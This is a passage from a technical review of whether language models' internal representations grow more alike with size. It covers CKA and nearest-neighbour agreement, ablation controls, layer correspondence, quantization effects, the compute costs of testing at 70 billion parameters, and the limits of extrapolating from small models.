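The evidence for the plateau comes from more models than the evidence for the rise. Only three of the 23 models, two from Pythia and one from Qwen3, have fewer than 1 billion parameters, and they appear in 48 of the 207 pairs. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so any rise within that family is due to parameter count, not data.

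Measurement error is unlikely to have caused the plateau. When the researchers estimated the directions from separate halves of the passages, the results had a rank correlation of at least 0.98 in all 14 models they checked. Higher scores were also possible, since CKA rose to 0.91 when Murphy and Brostow gave more weight to directions in which real text makes a layer vary. This weighted score doesn't change if one layer stretches its vectors and the next undoes the stretching, so it excludes a kind of difference that has no effect on a model's behaviour.

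Model size also had little effect in steering experiments. The researchers used the best linear map to carry word directions from each language model into image classifiers that had not been trained on text, then measured how much each direction raised the score of the matching class relative to the other classes. The average rise was between 3.40 and 3.98 natural-log units across language models that differed 200-fold in size.

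#### Agreement on neighbours

By contrast, agreement measured by mutual kNN, with k = 10 and chance set to zero, rose by 0.068 for each tenfold increase in size (95% interval 0.042 to 0.101). Murphy and Brostow also related each model's size to its average agreement with the other families, analyzing each family separately. Agreement rose with size in all five families, by 0.010 to 0.050 per tenfold increase. These slopes are smaller partly because only one model in each pair grows.

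OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 have no models below 1 billion parameters in this study, so their positive slopes come entirely from the range where CKA had levelled off. Agreement on neighbours therefore seems to keep rising above 1 billion parameters, which fits the Aristotelian view, this time without vision models. The evidence is modest because each of the three families has only three or four sizes, and larger models in a family may also have had more or better training data.

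#### Do ordinary activations level off too?

Murphy and Brostow report the plateau only for the directions that promote words. Ordinary activations were about equally alike in late layers, with an average CKA of 0.76, but the researchers don't report how that score changes with size. When they cut off extreme values and measured agreement with mutual kNN, agreement between activations rose with size, but the slope is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.113.

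So it is unknown whether CKA between activations levels off near 1 billion parameters. The evidence that neighbour agreement rises with model size is also weaker for activations than for word directions, because the lower limit of the rise is close to zero and cutting off extreme values reversed the trend in the BLOOMZ family.

### How much comes from the layers

Two language models could agree on these directions just because their output vectors u_t are similar, in which case the layers in between would add nothing to the agreement. To check this, Murphy and Brostow repeated the comparison with parts of the models removed or randomised.

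| What the comparison includes | CKA between families |
|---|---|
| Trained output vectors and trained layers | 0.78 |
| Trained output vectors only | 0.64 |
| Trained output vectors and layers reset to random values (ten models) | 0.57 |
| Trained models, after removing what the output vectors explain | 0.54 |
| Trained models, after removing word co-occurrence statistics | 0.72 |

Much of the agreement remains after the layers are reset because each block of layers adds its result to the vector it receives. The original vector passes through, so even a network with random layers keeps much of the similarity between the output vectors. Trained layers add about 0.21 to that baseline.

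The last row of the table is relevant to the idea that all models approach a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI). Murphy and Brostow computed PMI from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, then removed the influence of both PMI and GloVe, an older set of word vectors derived from co-occurrence counts. CKA fell only from 0.78 to 0.72, so the models share more than these simple statistics capture. But a sample of Wikipedia gives only a rough estimate of how words co-occur in the models' training text, so some influence of co-occurrence probably remains.

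These controls help explain how much the models agree, but not why agreement rises with model size. Murphy and Brostow report the controls as averages over models of different sizes, so the rise below 1 billion parameters could come from the output vectors, the layers or both.

### Family, capability and size

Gemma-3 models showed less agreement than all the other families, scoring between 0.66 and 0.71 at every size. Learning from images can't fully explain this, because the 1-billion-parameter version handles only text and also scored low. In two Gemma-3 models, one entry of the word directions varies far more than the others. The researchers saw this in no other family, but they did not test whether it lowers the scores.

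The gap between Gemma-3 and the overall average is about 0.1, roughly what a hundredfold increase in size would add on the fitted line. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) found a similar pattern when it measured how closely the distances between prompts in each model's representations resemble distances along the branches of a tree. On programming prompts, the measure differed by 0.256 between two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, one specialised in mathematics and the other in code. Differences in size within families shifted it by only about 0.03 on average. Comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another can therefore make a family difference look like an effect of size.

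Capability may also predict agreement better than size does. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied how context moves a word's representation in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", and in others about properties such as feelings or typical situations. A word's displacement is its vector in one of these other sentences minus its vector in the neutral one. They used debiased and calibrated CKA to compare the displacements in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with those in other base models.

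Agreement with this reference model correlated at 0.779 with the other models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation with parameter count was only 0.314, which was not statistically significant. A second score, based on the main directions of displacement, correlated at 0.808 with MMLU scores and 0.665 with parameter count.

The difference between the correlations with CKA is uncertain because they cover only 16 models. Rough 95% intervals are 0.46 to 0.92 for MMLU and −0.22 to 0.70 for size. Five of the 16 are smaller versions of Qwen2.5, from the same developer as the reference. If these five do well on MMLU for their size, any similarity to the reference that comes from their shared origin would strengthen the correlation with MMLU. Hu and colleagues also note that they cannot separate capability from the quality of the training data. Repeating the test with a reference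 from another family would show how much of the result depends on Qwen.

### Matching features in two sizes of Gemma-2

In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared two models more closely, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. They used sparse autoencoders to break each layer's representations into features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They then paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activity correlated most strongly with its own, using each feature only once.

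They compared the paired features' weights using two scores, SVCCA and RSA. SVCCA is a version of canonical correlation analysis that first discards the directions with little variation. The best match was between layer 14 of the small model and layer 19 of the large one, with an SVCCA of 0.73. Early layers scored around 0.35, and randomly paired features almost always scored below 0.03. RSA followed the same pattern across the layers but peaked at only 0.22.

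The two scores differ partly because SVCCA ignores stretching and RSA does not. The models can therefore contain much the same features but arrange them at different distances from one another. The higher score is more relevant to finding a feature in a large model that is already known from a small one, while the lower score is more relevant to the claim that the two models share one geometry.

The researchers also tested features for particular groups of concepts. SVCCA was 0.63 for "nature and people" but only 0.03 for "country and people", which they attribute to the second pair of concepts being a poor fit. The two scores also came from different pairs of layers, which might explain the difference just as well. The first compares layer 10 of both models, while the second compares layer 10 of the small model with layer 19 of the large one.

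Son and colleagues had to match features between the small and large models, and they didn't transfer any tools. Their results therefore don't establish their conclusion that researchers could develop tools on the small model and use them unchanged on the large one. The study also compared only two sizes from one developer, so it measures how similar those two models are but not how similarity changes with size.

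### The same sequence of layers at 70 billion parameters

Fewer comparisons include a 70-billion-parameter language model. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) gave 2,048 web texts to 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and computed mutual kNN with k = 10 between every layer of one model and every layer of another.

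One example text came from a series about training for ice climbing. Seven of its ten nearest neighbours in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B were also among its ten nearest in Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 10. Many of those texts had little to do with climbing but ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of the Llama model gave ten entirely different neighbours, six of which also appeared at layer 40 of the Gemma model.

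In all 276 pairs of models, layers at corresponding depths were more alike than other layers were. The difference was statistically significant for every pair, even in a test that allowed for the similarity of adjacent layers. Language models of very different sizes therefore seem to process text through a similar series of stages, and a small model can give a rough idea of what happens at each depth in a large one.

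The 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B corresponded unevenly to the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. The early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model matched a few in the smaller one. Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of any size need about 15 to 20 layers to parse their input, but that smaller models can compress the more abstract processing that follows into fewer layers.

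This affects studies that choose which layers to compare in advance. If the first 16 layers match one to one, the middle of a 32-layer model corresponds to layer 16 of an 80-layer model, not layer 40. Comparing both models at half depth would then understate their agreement, and by more as the difference in size grows.

Wolfram and Schein tested whether layers correspond, not whether agreement grows with size. Their results support a high level of agreement at 70 billion parameters but don't establish how agreement changes as models grow.

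### Hard problems, high scores

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether models that represent problems alike also solve them alike. They gave 800 problems to 16 models tuned to follow instructions. Fourteen of the models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the other two were Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. The problems came in equal numbers from tests of arithmetic (GSM8K), science (ARC), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and common sense (HellaSwag). The researchers compared the models' vectors at the last token of each problem, before the models began to answer.

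CKA averaged 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 smaller models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. When the analysis included the two largest models, the averages were 0.901 and 0.839.

Models were more alike on harder problems, the opposite of what one would expect if they became alike by getting the world right. Usama and Chang suggest that models facing a hard problem spread their attention thinly over the whole text, which leaves less room for individual differences. In the six models they checked, attention was more diffuse on harder problems. The idea also fits the materials models that were both inaccurate and alike on unfamiliar molecules.

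#### No correction for chance

Usama and Chang used ordinary linear CKA, with no debiasing or calibration. As safeguards, they mention subtracting the average from the activations and checking the results with a score based on nearest neighbours. Subtracting the average doesn't help, because it is already part of CKA and doesn't remove the bias.

The bias could be large, because each group has only about 200 problems and the vectors have up to 8,192 entries. Its size depends on how many dimensions the vectors effectively fill, which the study does not report. The formula from Shi and colleagues gives the chance level for several possible numbers of dimensions.

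| Effective dimensions of both layers | Chance CKA, 201 hard problems | Chance CKA, 224 easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The study's scores of 0.8 to 0.9 therefore can't be compared with the 0.78 of Murphy and Brostow, which is free of this bias. The hard problems also get slightly higher scores by chance because there are fewer of them.

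The nearest-neighbour check is more useful. Models shared 64.5% of their neighbours on hard problems and 58.4% on easy ones. Chance could account for only a few points of either score, so some difference between hard and easy problems is probably real.

#### A mixture of benchmarks

It is less clear that difficulty causes the difference, because the gap in CKA between hard and easy problems varied widely across the four benchmarks.

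| Problems | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Common sense | +0.007 |
| Arithmetic | −0.122 |
| All together | +0.067 |

The four separate gaps average only +0.02, so much of the overall gap may come from the mix of benchmarks in each group. All models presumably separate arithmetic problems from science questions, and CKA responds strongly to such broad divisions. A group with a more even mix would score higher even if difficulty made no difference. The separate gaps are also uncertain, because each benchmark contributes only about 50 hard problems on average, and having so few problems makes chance similarity even larger.

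Usama and Chang explain the arithmetic result by saying that few methods lead to a correct answer, so successful models must work alike. They acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result.

#### Before and after the decision

The same study divides each model at a "decision" layer, the first layer at which a simple classifier can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that models process a problem in similar ways but differ in how they produce an answer, and that findings about one model's late layers are unlikely to apply to another model.

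Other results make such a sharp drop doubtful. The study itself reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another analysis and does not explain the difference. Wolfram and Schein found late layers about as similar as early and middle ones, and Murphy and Brostow found the highest agreement in late layers. RSA did decline with depth in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, so the result depends partly on the choice of score.

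The type of input may also matter. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. The two were alike at all depths on web text, but their late layers differed on prompts that tested instruction following. The late layers of Usama and Chang's instruction-tuned models might differ on reasoning problems for a similar reason.

The researchers also tested whether models share information about correctness. A classifier trained on one model was right 66% of the time about whether another model would answer correctly, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions that the classifier used changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a broader test. The researchers infer that models share this information without using it. But a model can answer a question without information about whether it will be right, and removing a few directions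 out of thousands leaves most of the representation intact. Murphy and Brostow's steering experiments show that other shared directions do affect what models produce.

#### Untrained models score higher

Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours (59% against 44%), so chance similarity in wide layers can't fully explain the difference. Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar because of their design, and that training makes them less alike.

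Murphy and Brostow, who compared single words rather than whole problems, found the reverse: resetting the layers to random values lowered CKA from 0.78 to 0.57. As noted earlier, even random networks pass on surface properties of a text, such as its length. Trained models may replace some of this information with their own interpretation of the problem, so raw scores on whole problems may be a poor measure of what models have learned. Single words carry much less surface information, so more of the agreement has to come from training.

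#### What the two largest models add

Usama and Chang describe the gap between hard and easy problems as stable "across three orders of magnitude in model size", but the models range from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, a 48-fold difference, or about 1.7 orders of magnitude.

It is also unclear which models the scores at the top size cover. If they compare only the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models, they come from a single pair. If they cover all 16 models, 91 of the 120 pairs are the same as before, so the scores would have stayed similar even if the large models behaved rather differently.

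CKA rose by only 0.004 on hard problems and 0.009 on easy ones when the largest models were included, which would fit a plateau. But the chance level could have changed by more than that, because the largest models also have the widest layers. With no correction for chance and at most 29 new pairs, the study can't distinguish a plateau from a slow rise or a slow fall.

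## What a test at 70 billion parameters costs

The computing needed for a test at 70 billion parameters depends on whether the models already exist. Reading representations out of a finished model takes a few minutes on two data-centre GPUs, the processors that run large neural networks. Training new models that differ only in size or random seed takes hundreds of thousands of hours of GPU time per model.

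### Reading representations out of a finished model

To read out a model's representations, a researcher runs it once over each input and saves the vectors. The main obstacle is memory, because the GPUs have to hold all the parameters at once. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 6 GB, one with 70 billion 140 GB, and one with 405 billion 810 GB. A typical data-centre GPU has 80 GB.

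Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. If each caption has 100 tokens, 1,024 captions contain 102,400 tokens, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs

2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 102,400 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations.

A GPU such as NVIDIA's H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly 40% of its peak speed, so the calculation takes 36 seconds of GPU time.

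| Parameters | Weights | 80 GB GPUs needed | GPU time, 1,024 captions | GPU time, 1 million captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 1 | 1.5 seconds | 25 minutes |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 36 seconds | 10 hours |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | 3.5 minutes | 56 hours |

These times assume efficient software. Simple programs that spread a model's layers over several GPUs leave most of the GPUs idle while one works. Even at a tenth of the speed, a 70-billion-parameter model would process 1,024 captions in six minutes of GPU time. Longer captions take proportionally longer. A million captions of 500 words, like those Koepke and colleagues generated, would take the same model about 65 GPU-hours with efficient software.

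#### Storing and comparing the vectors

LLM360's *K2-V2*, an open model with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers with a width of 8,192. At two bytes per number, a vector of that width takes up 16 KB. The table gives the storage for a model of this shape.

| Inputs | One layer, one average vector per caption | All 80 layers | All 80 layers, every token kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 17 MB | 1.3 GB | 134 GB |
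| 1 million | 16 GB | 1.3 TB | 131 TB |

Averaging activations over tokens before saving them matters more for storage than the choice of layers. With averaging, even the activations from every layer for a million inputs fit on one ordinary disk.

The comparison itself also takes little compute. At the speeds Gröger and colleagues measured, 200 shuffles of all 1,920 layer pairs between an 80-layer language model and a 24-layer vision model would take about 40 seconds for CKA and 100 seconds for mutual kNN.

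#### What published studies used

Usama and Chang ran their two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, on two 80 GB GPUs. They ran the smaller models on a single 32 GB consumer GPU, moving part of the 14-billion-parameter model to the computer's main processor because it did not all fit on the GPU. They put the total at about 30 GPU-hours, though it is unclear whether this includes the two largest models. That would cost about $60 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

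Herbst and colleagues needed only one 80 GB GPU for all their experiments. At two bytes per parameter, such a GPU can hold at most 40 billion parameters, and somewhat fewer in practice because the calculation also needs memory. A group with one GPU can therefore study models of about 30 billion parameters but needs a second GPU for 70 billion.

Many researchers stay well below that limit. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, although much better open models were available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute this gap partly to engineering. A laboratory with 80 GB GPUs can manage models of up to 70 billion parameters, but a larger model usually has to run across several machines, and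 researchers have to fit their experiment into the software that divides the model up.

#### Gradients cost more

Some measurements need more than one pass through the model. Murphy and Brostow compared the directions that promote each word, which depend on how a small change at one layer affects the final layer. They estimated this effect from 256 passages of 128 tokens for most models, but only 128 passages for the models with 27 and 32 billion parameters. They don't say why they halved the sample, but the compute needed for gradients is a likely reason.

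The effect of an earlier layer on the final layer is a matrix with one row for each number in the final layer's vector. The most direct method computes each row with a separate backward pass, which works back from the output to the earlier layer and takes about as many operations as running the model forward. A model with 32 billion parameters typically has a width of 5,120, meaning its vectors contain 5,120 numbers, so it needs 5,120 backward passes over every passage. For 256 passages, a single forward pass takes 5 seconds of GPU time, while all the backward passes take about 7.5 hours. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a width of 8,192, the backward passes take about 26 hours.

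The estimated cost of a gradient-based test at 70 billion parameters is less than $100 per model at $2 per GPU-hour, which is thousands of times the cost of reading out vectors. The true cost is probably several times higher than this estimate, because backward passes need extra memory for intermediate results and short passages use a GPU inefficiently. Halving the number of passages would probably do little harm, since estimates from separate halves agreed closely in the models that Murphy and Brostow checked.

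### Shared computing facilities

A researcher without suitable GPUs can use someone else's. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps large open models in memory and lets many people run experiments on them at once. As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it, the researcher writes a short program specifying which internal values to read or change. NDIF inserts these steps into the running model and sends back only the values the researcher asked for. It splits very large models across several GPUs and sends the whole experiment to each part.

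For a similarity test with 1,024 captions, NDIF would have to send back about 17 MB per layer. According to its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, NDIF hosts Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and offers to load other models on request, including training checkpoints. Access is free for research and education, but users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart.

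Other public services run open models but may not expose their internals. Argonne National Laboratory in the US launched one in 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026). Switzerland's national supercomputing centre, CSCS, is starting another for Swiss academics. Researchers cannot measure a model's representations through a service that returns only text, however large the model is.

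### Does four-bit compression change the scores?

Researchers can save memory by storing each parameter in four bits instead of the usual 16, a technique called quantization. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model then take up about 35 GB and fit on one GPU, and those of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 200 GB and fit on three. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so the compressed model may not have the same representations.

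In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with compressed copies of itself on factual statements. Measured by linear CKA, each layer of the four-bit copy resembled the same layer of the original almost as closely as in an eight-bit copy. The two-bit copy's layers did not resemble the original's at all. They also compared the 50 directions in which the models' vectors vary most. Even on questions that the original answered correctly and the four-bit copy got wrong, these directions overlapped by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the two-bit copy, the overlap was close to zero.

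Four-bit compression therefore preserves the broad structure, at least in the models studied, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. But the trends with model size are small, so even slight damage could matter. Suppose the compression error is unrelated to the original vectors, and the compressed model has a CKA of 0.95 with its original. With enough inputs, the error then multiplies the model's CKA with any other model by 0.95. A true score of 0.78 would fall to 0.74, a loss that would cancel most of the 0.052 rise Murphy and Brostow found for a tenfold increase in size. If a researcher compressed only the largest model, a real rise could look like a plateau. Mutual kNN may be even more sensitive, because a small error can change the order of inputs that are nearly equally close.

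The error may be related to the vectors, though. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measured how compression changes the probabilities that 50 widely downloaded models give to texts. Eight-bit compression shifted these probabilities in nearly the same direction for related models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 among models based on Llama 2 and 0.96 among those based on Mistral. For models drawn at random from all families, the average was still 0.67. These results describe outputs rather than representations, but if the errors in representations are also partly shared, compression could make two models look more alike than they are.

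The damage also varies with the compression method. *SPEAR* (2026) used CKA to find the parts of a model that compression affects most. In a three-bit version of Llama-2-7B, the worst-affected part was in layer 30 after simple rounding but in layer 1 after GPTQ, a method that adjusts the remaining parameters to offset each rounding error. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it was in layer 1 after simple rounding and around layer 26 after GPTQ. A correction estimated on a small model may therefore not suit a large one.

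At 70 billion parameters, a researcher can avoid the problem by renting a second GPU for a few minutes. For larger models, the safest course is to compress every model being compared in the same way, then run as many as possible both compressed and uncompressed to see how much the scores change. Reducing the precision from 32 bits to 16 is not a concern, since it changed alignment scores by less than 0.004 in Murphy and Brostow's comparisons.

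### Training models for a controlled comparison

Released models differ in many ways besides size, so a controlled experiment requires training new ones. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to run the model forward and four to compute how to adjust the parameters.

A common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of compute is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model with 3 billion parameters needs 60 billion tokens, and one with 70 billion needs 1.4 trillion:

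- 3 billion parameters: 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (60 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹ operations
- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

The larger run takes about 540 times as many operations, because both the parameters and the tokens increase 23-fold. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per GPU, the smaller run takes 750 GPU-hours and the larger one about 410,000. Eight GPUs could finish the smaller run in four days, while the larger one would take 1,000 GPUs 17 days.

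Training ten models with different random seeds would take 7,500 GPU-hours at 3 billion parameters and 4.1 million GPU-hours at 70 billion. At $2 per GPU-hour, the ten smaller models would cost $15,000 and the ten larger ones $8.2 million.

Compute therefore limits controlled experiments at 70 billion parameters far more than it limits observation. One training run at that size takes as many operations as running the model on 1,024 captions 41 million times.

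#### Holding the training text fixed

Following the rule of thumb is a poor way to isolate the effect of parameter count, because the larger model gets 23 times as much text. The small-model experiments showed that more text can raise alignment by itself. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train both sizes on the same text.

| Training text | One run, 3 billion parameters | One run, 70 billion parameters | Ten runs, 70 billion parameters |
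|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter | 750 GPU-hours | 410,000 | 4.1 million |
| 60 billion tokens for both | 750 | 17,500 | 175,000 |
| 1.4 trillion tokens for both | 17,500 | 410,000 | 4.1 million |
| 12 trillion tokens for both | 150,000 | 3.5 million | 35 million |

Training both sizes on 60 billion tokens is the cheapest way to isolate parameter count. Training ten large models this way would cost about $350,000 and take less than half the compute of one run under the rule of thumb. But each large model would be trained on less than one token per parameter, far less than any model people use, and its representations might not resemble those of a fully trained one.

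Two real models show that the more expensive rows are realistic. LLM360's *K2* has 65 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 21 per parameter. By the same formula, this took about 380,000 GPU-hours. Its successor, K2-V2, trained on about 12 trillion tokens, roughly 170 per parameter, which took 3.5 million GPU-hours by that formula. A controlled experiment that copied current practice would therefore need almost nine times as many GPU-hours as one that followed the rule of thumb.

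Training a model also takes exploratory work beyond the final run. Ai2's *omai compute now live* estimates that this exploration can account for 82% of the total effort. If the first 70-billion-parameter run made up the other 18%, the exploration would add about 1.9 million GPU-hours. Researchers could avoid much of it by reusing a published recipe, and they would need to do the rest only once for all ten seeds.

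#### Further training of an existing model

Some controlled experiments can start from a finished model. To test whether reinforcement learning makes models less alike, for example, researchers need only repeat that stage with different seeds. This takes much less compute than pretraining but more memory than reading out vectors. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and running averages that guide each update. That comes to 1.1 TB at 70 billion parameters (14 GPUs with 80 GB each) and 6.5 TB at 405 billion (81 GPUs).

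Ai2 (2025), a nonprofit research institute, used 256 GPUs to further train a 405-billion-parameter model. A university group could more plausibly run such an experiment at 70 billion parameters than train ten models from scratch.

### Few independent models to compare

Spending more on GPUs would not make an observational study much more informative, because few developers have released models of about 70 billion parameters that they trained from scratch. Many models with different names derive from the same model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, is a Llama model trained further on text generated by DeepSeek-R1. Taking one model each from Llama, Qwen2.5, K2-V2 and the Swiss family Apertus gives only six pairs, compared with the 207 pairs in Murphy and Brostow's study of smaller models.

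Repeated runs are scarcer still. PolyPythias stops at 410 million parameters, and at 70 billion there is typically one run per developer.

#### Public training checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Checkpoints let researchers measure how alignment changes with the amount of training text at a fixed parameter count, without training a model themselves.

| Family | Sizes | What is public |
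|---|---|---|
| K2 | 65 billion | Intermediate checkpoints, data and code |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | Checkpoints from several stages of training, data and code |
| Apertus 1.0 | 8 and 70 billion | Intermediate checkpoints and code |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Intermediate checkpoints, data and code |

EPFL's *Apertus* describes version 1.0 of Apertus, which ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS developed. Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026, and CSCS (2026) quotes a project leader as saying that it isn't an entirely new model. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* explains that the developers continued training version 1.0, adding 2 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model and 4 trillion for the smaller one. It said intermediate checkpoints would follow within weeks. Because version 1.5 starts from version 1.0, the two do not count as independent models. But version 1.5 can also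 process images and sound, so comparing both versions with a vision model could show whether learning from pictures raises alignment at 70 billion parameters.

The Apertus team has also released the Apertus Mini suite, 16 smaller models meant to demonstrate compression and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. This imitation makes them, like the DINOv3 models, a misleading test of how alignment changes with size.

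Interconnects' *Olmo 3* covers the models that Ai2 released at 7 and 32 billion parameters. In October 2026, Ai2 published Olmo-core 3, software for training larger models of a different type, called mixtures of experts.

Researchers could test whether K2-V2 and Apertus become more alike as training goes on by comparing 20 checkpoints from each, matched by the number of training tokens. This experiment would be new at this size. The 40 checkpoints would take up 5.6 TB of disk space, and running 1,024 captions through all of them would take less than half an hour of GPU time. However, developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of training, so a checkpoint from the middle is not equivalent to a finished model trained on less text.

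#### Two parameter counts for one model

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Such a model has two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for any one token. NVIDIA's *Models* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 552 billion parameters in total and 8 billion active, and Nemotron 3 Ultra with 550 billion in total and 55 billion active. The two models are almost the same size in total, but Nemotron 3 Ultra has about seven times as many active parameters.

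K2-V2 is a *dense* model, meaning that all of its 70 billion parameters are active for every token. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has about eight times as many total parameters as K2-V2 but only about a ninth as many active ones. A forecast that alignment will rise with parameter count could therefore be right or wrong for the same two models, depending on whether it uses total or active parameters.

The total parameter count determines how much memory a model needs, which for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is about 1.1 TB at two bytes per parameter. The active parameter count determines the compute, so running 1,024 captions through DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would take about 4 seconds of GPU time, a ninth of the time for K2-V2.

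The National Research Platform, a shared computing network for US researchers, lists a version of Kimi with 1 trillion parameters and GLM-5 with 744 billion in its *Available Models*. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 TB, which fills 25 GPUs with 80 GB each. A laboratory that can run a 70-billion-parameter model on two GPUs will therefore often need a shared facility for the largest open models, even though the calculation is short.

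#### Closed models

Outside researchers can't run this test on the strongest models, however much computing power they have. Services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini return text but not the vectors the models compute in between, so outsiders can compare the models' outputs but not their representations.

The developers could run the test themselves without releasing any weights. For 1,024 inputs, the table of similarities at one layer contains 523,776 different pairs, which would fit in a file of about 1 MB. If several developers published such tables, using the same inputs and the same rule for choosing layers, anyone could work out how alike their models are. Readers would have to trust that each developer had followed the protocol, but the computing needed would be negligible.

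## What a trend among small models can say about large ones

Suppose a research group measures language models with up to 3 billion parameters and finds that alignment rises with size. To forecast alignment at 70 billion, the group has to make four assumptions, all open to doubt: that the rise continues at the same rate, that size causes it rather than another difference between the models, that large models work much like small ones, and that the later stages of training don't change alignment much.

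### One slope, two forecasts

Murphy and Brostow found that CKA between language models from different families rose by 0.052 when both models were ten times larger. Going from 3 to 70 billion parameters is log₁₀(70/3) = 1.37 tenfold steps, so a straight line predicts a rise of

1.37 × 0.052 ≈ 0.07.

The 95% interval for the slope, 0.022 to 0.087, implies a rise in alignment of 0.03 to 0.12. If alignment levels off near 1 billion parameters, as it seems to in the same data, the rise is zero.

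This forecast compares a pair of 70-billion-parameter models with a pair of 3-billion-parameter models. The regression averages the two models' sizes on a logarithmic scale, so if only one model grows, the predicted rise is half as large.

The range from 0.03 to 0.12 reflects uncertainty about the slope of the line, but it assumes that a straight line is the right shape. Results from small models can hardly show whether it is. The table compares a line with the published slope, set to 0.77 at 1 billion parameters, with a curve that goes flat at 1 billion. The curve is fitted as closely as possible to the line at five Pythia model sizes.

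| Parameters | Straight line | Plateau from 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.729 | 0.727 |
| 410 million | 0.750 | 0.754 |
| 1 billion | 0.770 | 0.780 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.778 | 0.780 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| 70 billion | 0.866 | 0.780 |

Up to 2.8 billion parameters, the two curves differ by at most 0.015. Differences between model families are much larger. Gemma-3, for example, scores about 0.1 below the average. A study of small models alone could therefore fit either curve, even though the curves differ by 0.086 at 70 billion. The forecast also spans a larger increase in size than the data, about 23-fold (3 billion to 70 billion) compared with 19-fold (160 million to 3 billion).

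Such a study might also find a slope steeper than the published 0.052, which comes from models of up to 32 billion parameters and so averages the early rise with the flat part that follows. A line fitted only to the early rise would overshoot the results for large models by more than the published line does.

Extrapolation has already failed once in this field. The line that Koepke and colleagues fitted to 19 language models was a poor predictor of newer models' alignment with vision.

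### Hundreds of pairs, five families

Murphy and Brostow estimated their slope from 207 pairs of models, but those pairs include only 23 different models. The smallest Pythia model appears in 16 of them. If its training run was unlucky, all 16 scores are distorted.

To see how much this matters, suppose each model i shifts the score of every pair it belongs to by its own amount aᵢ, with standard deviation σ:

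score of pair (i, j) = average + aᵢ + aⱼ.

The mean score over all pairs of n models then has a standard error of 2σ/√n. Treating the pairs as independent gives 2σ/√(n(n − 1)), which is too small by a factor of √(n − 1). That factor is 3.6 for 14 models and 4.7 for 23.

Real scores also vary for reasons specific to each pair, so the true factor is lower. But published error bars often don't account for the problem. Usama and Chang computed their intervals by resampling 91 pairs from 14 models, and *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* likewise uses pairs of 16 models as the units for its error bands.

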